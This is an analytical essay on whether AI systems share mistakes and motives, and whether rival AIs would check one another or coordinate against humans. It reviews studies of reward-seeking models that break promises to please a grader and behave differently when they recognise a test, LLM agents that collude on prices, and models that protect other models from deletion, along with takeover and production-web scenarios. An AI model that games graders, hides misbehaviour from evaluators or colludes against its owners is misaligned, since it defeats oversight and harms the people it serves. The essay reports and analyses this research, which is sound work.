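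AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models now well behind the best, to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that figure above 1.3.

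Spiro's measure probably overstates the models' similarity. He defines a forecaster's error as the stated probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would make identical errors. Even if each added random scatter of about 20 percentage points to their answers, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86 on questions that split evenly between yes and no. Some of the 0.77 may therefore come from events the models couldn't foresee. But at least some of those events were foreseeable, since the Metaculus crowd's average squared error on the same questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

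Spiro also checked whether people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After he allowed for that, each percentage point of difference between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.023 points towards the models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Metaculus forecasters are skilled and unlikely to copy a chatbot. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI errors stay out of human judgement.

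Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors already followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but it is a guess because there are only five topics to compare.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Models that share no flaw can still fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two unrelated models misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each model misses 30% overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will miss the same question 9% of the time. The actual figure is about 15%.

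This is the main objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Nikhil Garg also worked on the study of shared wrong answers that the paper criticizes. The three researchers reanalyzed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues used, estimating a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, as psychologists do with exam results. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

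That doesn't necessarily support Hanson, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that falls in it just looks hard. For example, when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost unrelated to one another, but the similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't settle whether the models on one of the leaderboards are diverse or so uniform that the method can't detect it. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

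Goel and colleagues had also checked the effect of question difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This makes it less likely that difficulty explains why better models make more similar mistakes. It is weaker evidence about how much of the overall similarity would remain under a different baseline.

The cause of a joint failure matters less to Hanson's argument than to the choice of remedy. If ten systems all mishandle a crisis because it is hard, the economy has still lost all ten. Buying from several developers protects a firm against one developer's flaw, but not against a situation that defeats every developer's system. Human managers also fail together in hard situations, so a fair test of Hanson's view would measure whether AI systems do so more often than the people they replace. Hardly any of this research makes that comparison on the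 same tasks.

A bigger gap between these studies and the arithmetic above is that the studies measure mistakes models make all the time, while the 1% in the example is the probability of a rare event that brings down every system. Nobody can estimate that probability from exam questions.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

So far the shared causes have produced shared mistakes, but reinforcement learning might produce shared motives. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do the task, but it may also learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that instead, which researchers call reward-seeking.

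A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could rig a programming test but writes honest code only because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it cheating. Ordinary tests can't distinguish such a model from one that is trying to do what its developers want, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

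Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy was then given a programming task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

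The team ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also favored the grader's coding style preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

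A different model, gpt-oss-120b, gave a similar result. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 points on average. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward shifted by 86 points.

The o3 versions behind these numbers were not the product that OpenAI released, and they all come from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But Højmark and colleagues point to signs of reward-seeking in versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training, which speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. If some training runs produce reward-seekers and others don't, part of Hanson's safety margin remains, because the sound systems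 can keep working when the others fail.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the margin to shrink. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards helps on many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

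An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, predicts from a toy model that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. On each task, the AI can improve either by learning tricks specific to that task or by thinking about what the grader will reward. The tricks may be of little use on other tasks, but thinking about the grader can help on all of them. As training includes more kinds of tasks, more of them reinforce this habit, so it can become dominant even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks need to be.

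The toy model assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking. The post treats the model as a source of hypotheses for experiments, which seems right. But AI companies all have commercial reasons to train on more kinds of tasks. If such training does favor reward-seeking, as the model predicts, firms that share no code or data could independently produce AI systems with the same motive.

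Reward-seekers might also share a trigger for failure. Højmark and colleagues argue that their good behaviour depends on a grader being present and having some power over them, so an event that weakened supervision across the economy could affect all of them at once. Testing might give little warning, since a reward-seeker does well on a test because it is a test. In a passage that *While I've written on this many times before* quotes, Hanson argues that a decade-long transition leaves plenty of time for standard testing practices to notice such problems, and he may be right about ordinary faults. But OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised even their questions about reward-seeking as a trap.

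### What would count as a shared aim?

Most of the evidence on how similar AI models are comes from mistakes they share, such as giving the same wrong date for a battle. We can infer almost nothing from these mistakes about what the models would do if they ran companies. The hardest step in arguing from this evidence that models would turn on their owners together is showing that missing the same exam questions predicts that kind of behavior.

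Similar training doesn't always produce similar characters, either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model sixty times from the same starting point on the same questions, letting it score its own answers. The sixty resulting models all differed, and they included a Party loyalist, a lover of the universe and one that praised its own essays. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and companies don't let their models choose their own rewards. An outside grader with fixed standards would probably have made the sixty models more alike.

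Good behaviour can spread in the same way as bad. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. If all developers adopted a method like this and it worked, it could make most AI systems sound. The method would still be a single point of failure, because any hidden fault in it would be in all of those systems.

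To show that systems share an aim, researchers would need to see them pursue the same kind of result by different means. When someone blocks one route to a result, a system that aims at it has reason to find another, while a system that is merely mistaken does not. The belief-changing experiment of Højmark and colleagues is a good start because it tests what a model's behaviour tracks. The evidence would be much stronger if finished, safety-trained models from several companies all shifted towards the grader, and also departed from their owners' wishes in similar ways when they had no reason to suspect a test. The results from o3, gpt-oss-120b and Olmo 3 are much weaker than that, and they don't all agree.

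Saying that two AI systems have "the same aim" could mean that they want the same outcome, or that each wants the same kind of thing for itself. Two reward-seekers that each want a high score for themselves share an aim only in the second sense, like two burglars who each want money. If supervision lapsed, both might cheat their owners in the same week, and the owners would suffer a correlated failure without either system helping the other.

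## Would rival AIs check one another or combine against humans?

Disloyal AI systems would be much harder to stop if they helped each other, but Hanson expects rivalry among them to protect people. In his June 2022 post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he points out that an army has to consider every other army that might oppose it, and that a tenant can leave a bad landlord. In his view, a clever AI system would likewise face equally clever competitors, and humans would have their own AI advisers.

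That protection fails if the AI systems side with each other. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system. Hanson calls this claim implausible, and Kokotajlo challenged him on this in the discussion that followed.

### The exchange with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. Yudkowsky thought they would naturally settle into cooperating with one another and leaving humans out. He thought humans couldn't join their agreements, for example because humans couldn't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. On this view, the AI systems could agree to exclude people without merging, and even while competing fiercely with one another.

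Kokotajlo noted that European states fought each other constantly, yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American prophet who reasoned like Hanson and advised his people to sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power, which would have been disastrous.

He also suggested that all the AIs but one might join with humans to defeat the last one, but then the winners would have to decide whom to exclude next. As AI systems grew stronger, humans would become a burden to their AI allies, which could fight more freely without having to protect human bystanders. An AI faction that needed human support early on could win it with false promises.

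Hanson replied that he could believe AI systems would become powerful, but he doubted that they would "naturally form a coalition of them against us". Kokotajlo had mentioned horses among the creatures that humans ganged up on. Hanson objected that "humans weren't built by horses and integrated into a horse society", and that humans did not each start out serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered that building the AI systems gives people a huge advantage only if they use it to give the systems the right aims or to limit what the systems can do. He expected AI systems to coordinate far better than humans, who are far from the limit of how well minds could coordinate. AI systems might, for instance, inspect each other's code. Even conspirators only slightly smarter than humans might succeed, since ordinary humans have carried out coups.

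Kokotajlo made up a story to address the point about service. Atlantis is an island empire with roughly the technology of ancient Greece when European explorers find it in 1500. Cliffs line the whole coast, so nobody can land without permission. Religious law lets Atlanteans use European guns and machines but forbids them to learn European languages or understand European ideas. This ban represents humans' inability to keep up with AI. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans of 1500 should expect to lose their rights or their lives long before 1800, even though the change is gradual and the Europeans began as servants.

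### How far the analogies hold

The colonial record partly supports Kokotajlo. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no African representatives present. But Europeans also allied with non-Europeans. Many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala helped Spain conquer the Aztec Empire. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, though both took territory from it.

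Such protection could end suddenly. Native American nations around the Great Lakes had long played France and Britain off against each other. When France gave up its claims there in 1763, the nations lost that leverage, and many were at war with Britain within months. The prophet's advice was therefore reasonable only while the rivals stayed evenly matched and close by, which made it a poor basis for permanent safety.

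Hanson's objection still applies to all these cases, because the colonised peoples had no part in forming what Europeans wanted. It also applies to the Atlantis story, where the Europeans arrive as servants but already have their own wishes and a common identity. If each of them sincerely wanted whatever his Atlantean employer wanted, it wouldn't matter that they outnumbered the Atlanteans 100 to 1. The story is a good answer to the claim that gradual change and a humble start are enough to keep newcomers loyal. It can't show that AI systems would prefer each other to their owners, because the story's premise is that the Europeans have the equivalent preference.

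Medieval Egypt is a real case closer to Hanson's description. Its sultans bought boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, who owed loyalty to the master who bought them. In 1250 a group of mamluks killed a new sultan who threatened their position, and mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517, although their factions often fought one another. Neither training and personal service nor rivalry among the soldiers prevented the takeover. But the mamluks had ordinary human ambitions, and the dispute is over whether AI systems would have anything similar.

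### When does the weakest party matter?

A simple voting game shows when rival AIs would need human support. Suppose several parties hold 100 units of power between them, and any group with at least 51 units decides the outcome. If two AI systems hold 49 units each and humans hold 2, no party can win alone, but any two can win together. Humans are then as pivotal as either AI system, even though they have only about a twenty-fifth as much power.

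If three AI systems hold 34, 33 and 32 units and humans hold 1, any two of the AI systems can beat the third even if humans side with it. Humans therefore never change the result, although no AI system is close to a majority.

| Units held by AI systems | Units held by humans | Who can win | Do humans matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49 | 2 | Any two parties | As much as either AI system |
| 51, 47 | 2 | The strongest AI system alone | Never |
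| 34, 33, 32 | 1 | Any two AI systems | Never |
| 24.5 each for four systems | 2 | Any three parties | As much as any AI system |

Having more rival AI systems doesn't reliably give humans more influence. Humans with 2 units have influence when they face two or four equal AI systems, because the AI systems can split evenly. Against three equal AI systems, humans would need nearly a quarter of all power to have any influence. With two AI systems, a shift of just two units from one to the other leaves humans with none.

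Humans could hold the balance of power between rival AI systems and still be unsafe, because the members of a winning coalition may turn on each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, found that under simple majority rule, coalitions of three or more can hold together but coalitions of two generally can't. Suppose two AI systems hold 49 and 48 units of power and humans hold 3, and a majority of the remaining power can always expel a member. If humans help the stronger AI system expel the weaker one, the stronger system then holds 49 of the remaining 52 units and can expel the humans too. In every other pair, the stronger member could also expel the weaker one, so all three parties may stay together.

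If three AI systems hold 34%, 33% and 32% and humans hold 1%, the same reasoning goes against humans. The AI systems can expel humans and then stay allied, because if two of them expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be exposed to the stronger. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction, and it doesn't require the AI systems to like each other. But they would gain only the humans' 1%, so trade with humans or an interest in keeping property secure among themselves might be enough to stop them.

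In a real war, 51 units don't reliably beat 49 as they do in the game, and a weak side may be able to do enough damage that winning isn't worthwhile. The game also leaves out the possibility that humans hold the deciding share but can't tell which AI system's offer is honest. Alliances depend, too, on whether the partners can commit to them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, lists the inability to make credible commitments among the main causes of destructive conflict. It suggests that AI systems might overcome this by making themselves transparent to one another, which would help them trust each other more than humans could trust them. Most results on this are still theoretical.

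Kokotajlo's conclusion depends most on the assumption that each AI system is already a party in its own right, acting for itself. Hanson has in mind firms and states in which AI systems work for human owners. If those systems are loyal, each of the large parties includes people, and the party with one unit is whoever owns no powerful AI. The large parties could still combine and treat those people terribly, but their coalition would include humans as well as AI systems.

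### Do AI agents collude on prices?

Pricing games are the best-developed test of whether separately owned AI systems hold back from competing. Collusion usually means secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. When applied to AI agents, the word describes their behavior without implying intention, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) specifies for its own use of the term.

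Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They could communicate only through prices, and neither knew that its competitor was a computer. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, and the result held in a later test with GPT-5.2.

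Reasoning about avoiding price wars contributed to the high prices. When the researchers reset a game and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents charged less when told in their instructions that lower prices could increase sales.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how well such collusion survives when the agents differ. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and told some of them to care only about immediate profit.

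| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These figures give Hanson some support, since collusion almost disappeared with five sellers. But a difference in ability did little to prevent collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

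*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four AI sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with as little reasoning as possible. Each combination of models ran twenty times, for 200 periods each time. On the paper's profit scale, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would earn. Four Claude sellers averaged 0.79, four Gemini sellers 0.72 and four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Four GPT sellers averaged −0.15, but only because their prices usually drifted so high that they lost customers.

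A market with one seller from each company averaged 0.02, with prices close to the competitive level. This is only weak evidence that diversity reduces collusion, because the difference from the single-model markets is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. A market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers averaged 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone. Across all the mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in the unmixed ones.

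Some high prices hurt the sellers themselves, so they weren't a sign of clever cooperation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets the price stayed there, leaving each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agents also kept prices 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark when they chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Simpler software seems to have had a similar effect outside the laboratory. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. Lee notes that margins rose only when both local rivals had adopted the software.

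These experiments matter for Hanson's argument because they show that competition can weaken without anybody planning it. But the agents were doing what their owners had asked, and the firms kept the extra profit at the expense of customers. None of the agents had to choose between its owner and another AI system, as a coalition against humans would require.

### Do AI systems favour their own kind?

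In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a single round of this game in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Eight of them betrayed the other player essentially every time. The ninth, the much older GPT-4o, chose more or less at random.

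The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the stated similarity was 80%, doing so 70% of the time, and never cooperated above 90%.

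The models' written reasoning justified cooperation mainly by self-interest, since cooperating looks better if the other player will probably make the same choice. Similarity from shared training could therefore help AI systems cooperate even if they care nothing for each other. Weak evidence of similarity was also enough to influence the models, as Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were pure noise.

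Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why. Suppose each agent expects any other agent to copy its change of strategy with probability b. In a stable outcome among n agents, each one's loss, compared with the best outcome in which all act alike, is at most

1 − b^(n−1)

of the range between its best and worst payoffs. With b at 0.9, the loss is at most 10% for two agents. For Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences it could be as much as 86%, so high similarity by itself guarantees them very little. They might still cooperate in other ways, for example through binding agreements.

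Other experiments have had mixed results. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested cooperated more than people did in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% when partners kept changing, while a Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs, though they were far weaker than today's models. These results suggest that whether AI systems cooperate depends heavily on the model and the game, and they give little support to a general tendency toward or against cooperation.

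A preference for other AI systems would be more direct evidence for Kokotajlo. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models choose between products, and between academic papers, described by either a human or an AI model. Çelebi's *New research finds AI prefers content from other AIs* (2025) reports that the models consistently preferred the AI-written descriptions. That could put people at a disadvantage in an economy where AI systems do the buying, but preferring a style of writing is very different from forming an alliance. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study in which models acted to keep other models from being deleted, though the researchers don't claim that the models were motivated to protect them, and critics suspect that the design of the test explains the result.

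People already seem to favour other people over AIs. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants play a game much like the voting example. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could settle the division. Everyone was human, but the screen labelled some players as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled human had one opponent of each kind and made a two-person deal, they chose the opponent labelled human 62.9% of the time. Players labelled AI, who couldn't see their own label, showed no clear preference.

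The main weakness of a purely mathematical treatment of coalitions may be that people often include everyone. Across all the groups, 57.8% of agreements included all three players, although two would have been enough. Nobody knows whether AI agents would be as inclusive. Researchers could find out by running the same game with AI agents that bargain for human owners, and including some deals that raise the agents' own scores but leave the owners worse off. If agents from different companies still served their owners' interests, that would support Hanson's doubts about a coalition much better than any analogy with horses can.

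## Can competition remove human control even if each AI obeys its owner?

If developers solved intent alignment, every AI system would try to do what its owner wants. None would be an influence-seeker of the kind Christiano describes or want to join others against its owner. Humans could still lose control of the economy if the owners who supervised their AI least also grew fastest. In this argument, the failure is caused by competition, which Hanson relies on to keep failures tolerable.

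### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is to blame. In the first version, technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business. It studies a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and can do almost all of the managers' work, even settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

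The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings and power, and others have robots that can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of the companies develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

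At first people do very well, because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. But human-run banks are too slow for it, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humans or merely appeasing them. Courts can't help either, because competition law is meant to prevent harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

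Critch then changes the details, but all the variants end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow or lose importance. A much faster variant begins with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency. There are five of them after a month, and after five months they have deals with almost every major company.

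Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Likewise, making one AI system or company safe wouldn't stop the production web, because another company would take over its role. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual systems.

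Critch's variants give good reason to think that the order of automation needn't matter. But they can't show that competition is strong enough to push humans out, because Critch assumes this in every version. Testing this assumption would require varying how much faster a company grows when it drops human control.

### How fast would selection work?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. For competition to select among firms, the firms must differ from one another and stay much the same from year to year, and some kinds must grow faster than others. This process doesn't require genes or anyone who wants the result.

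The replicator equation describes what follows:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

Here xᵢ is the market share of firms of type i, gᵢ is their growth rate, and ḡ is the average growth rate across all types, weighted by market share. A type gains share whenever it grows faster than average.

Suppose there are only two types, firms that keep human supervision and firms that don't. Each type starts with half the market, and supervised firms grow more slowly by a fixed gap s. After t years the supervised firms' share is

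1 / (1 + e^(st))

Their share falls to about 12% after 100 years if the gap is 2 percentage points a year, and after 10 years if it is 20 points.

| Growth gap per year | Supervised share falls to 12% after | Supervised share falls to 1% after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 400 years | 920 years |
| 2 points | 100 years | 230 years |
| 20 points | 10 years | 23 years |
| 200 points | 1 year | 2.3 years |

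As with agency rents, a falling share of the economy doesn't have to mean falling wealth. If supervised firms grow at 3% a year and the others at 5%, the supervised firms will still be about 19 times their original size after a century.

The gap probably depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose supervision slows a firm's growth by a tenth. With today's doubling time of about fifteen years, the supervised share would take about 430 years to fall to 12%. If the economy doubled every three months, as Hanson expects after the transition, the same fall would take about seven years. Firms can safely ignore this handicap today, but it could matter a great deal under Hanson's own forecast.

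Firms can also copy their rivals, so a practice can spread faster than the firms that first adopted it grow. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which responded to the success of Google's Chrome by retiring Internet Explorer and building its replacement on Chrome's underlying technology. Companies could abandon human supervision just as quickly, without any of them going out of business.

But dropping supervision may not make a firm grow faster. Suppose unsupervised firms would grow at 5% a year by reinvesting their returns, while supervised firms grow at 3%. If the unsupervised firms lost 2% of their capital each year to mistakes that a human would have caught, the gap would disappear and the supervised share would stop falling. A government could get the same result with an annual 2% levy on unsupervised firms' capital.

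### Firms, states and AI systems

Hendrycks published his argument in March 2023, when chatbots were the most familiar AI systems. He expected many AI agents to spread gradually through the economy, as Hanson does, but he thought rivalry between companies and between militaries would favour agents that deceive people and gain power. He describes companies giving up control step by step. For a year, an AI produces good advertisements by following detailed instructions, so its owners then tell it only to run the next campaign. Later they let it use bank accounts and hire and fire staff.

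In one of his examples, a careful company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so its owner will tend to do better. Both AIs follow their instructions, and the harm comes from the less careful instruction being more profitable. Competition among firms can therefore be dangerous even when every AI does what its owner intends. But firms are usually subject to a government that can change what is profitable, for example by raising fines.

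States have no such authority above them. They rarely disappear now, but they copy successful rivals. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, France introduced general conscription, and Japan later replaced its French military advisers with German ones. A government that believed its rival's automated army could react faster might take its own officers out of the chain of command, even if it would rather neither side did.

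Developers and customers do most of the selecting among AI systems themselves. If owners can tell which systems serve them well, selection should produce obedient systems, much as thousands of years of breeding have produced dogs that remain under farmers' control. Hendrycks notes that a product can also spread by only appearing useful, which is again a problem when owners can't judge the work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, leaving people with less control over the new systems' inner workings.

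Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, by which he means that it spreads an AI's design at human expense, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job often fits this definition, so being selfish in this sense is weak evidence that an AI would harm its owner. He also expects selection to work very quickly, with millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. But software can copy itself exactly, so even a million generations may produce no variation unless people or AIs keep changing the design.

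### Where does the harm come in?

In the comments under Critch's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the production web looked like ordinary misalignment, since the systems don't serve their owners. Christiano agreed. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible. It could then hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition may determine how such companies invest, in his view, but not what people do with the profits.

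He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board that things were going wrong. If food and oxygen were running short, loyal AI systems should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero, so small imperfections could compound. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first checks regularly with its board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop asking, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board wishes the others would slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

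Christiano thought this system was plainly misaligned. He considered an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want to be a standard example of misalignment. Another commenter suggested that the two disagreed about how hard the checks would be. The system was only slightly misaligned if a small team could realign it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if realigning it took nearly as much work as training it.

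Christiano is right about the original story, in which training has given the companies objectives that their boards can't identify. The version with the chief executive is harder to dismiss, because the AI gives an honest warning and then does as it is told. Still, a loyal AI could work at full speed without asking permission and hand over the money whenever the board wanted it, so the board would still control the company's purpose even after losing control of its operations.

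Owners can also harm one another through AI systems that obey perfectly. Suppose a thousand people each own a firm, and each firm can earn an extra $10 by releasing a pollutant that does $100 of damage, spread evenly across the owners. Each owner gains $10 from her own firm's pollution and loses only ten cents, so a loyal AI will advise her to pollute. If every firm pollutes, each owner gains $10 and loses $100. Another commenter gave a similar example, in which a company raises its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

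Economists call such harms externalities, and they are the clearest answer to Christiano's question about where the harm comes from. But loyal AI systems would also tell all thousand owners that a ban would leave each of them $90 better off. Critch noted that competition law can hinder such agreements between companies. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, since companies that agree to slow down together look much like a cartel.

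Carl Shulman, another participant who studies risks from advanced AI, thought governments would step in. The leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over dangers far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that an unregulated race was likely to kill them too. There are only a few leading powers, so they could bargain with each other, and they could give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the leading powers.

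He expected leaders to treat the danger more like nuclear war than climate change, because their own lives would be at stake. But for most of the production web story, the danger seems remote and people keep getting richer, as with climate change. Honest advisers could make up for that by warning leaders of the danger early. Intent alignment would therefore prevent many versions of the story, but only if leaders listened and could agree on what to do.

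War may be the hardest case. Critch describes two countries that each monitor the other's weapons and threaten massive retaliation. One detection system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same whether machines launch the weapons or human officers launch them on the machines' advice. One participant in the discussion added a version in which the AI systems are loyal but bad at bargaining, and sincerely persuade their leaders that hair-trigger threats are the best strategy. Shulman doubted that AI powerful enough to be in charge of such weapons would forecast the result so badly. The participant replied that leaders might trust an AI on military bargaining because it had done well at other things.

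### Can owners who care about people keep up?

Companies that reinvest everything might outgrow loyal companies that pay out their profits. Critch worried that entities whose only plan is to acquire more resources would tend to outcompete entities that also want good things for people.

Christiano thought the effect was real but very slow. He estimated that if an owner saved 95% of her income in a world where the average was 99%, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, her share falls by only about a third, which further supports his view that the effect is slow.

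A second calculation shows why human living costs may not matter much in the long run. Two groups each start with $100 of capital that returns 20% a year. One group reinvests everything. The other spends a fixed $15 a year on living well and reinvests the rest. At a 20% return, $75 of its capital covers that spending forever, and the remaining $25 grows at the full 20%. The second group's share of the total therefore falls from 50% towards 20%, but no lower. If it spent only $2 a year, its share would settle at about 47%.

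If the second group always spent three-quarters of its income, however rich it became, its share would fall towards zero. So the outcome depends heavily on whether people's spending grows as fast as their wealth. It also depends on whether the cost of keeping people alive stays constant, and rising land and energy prices might increase it.

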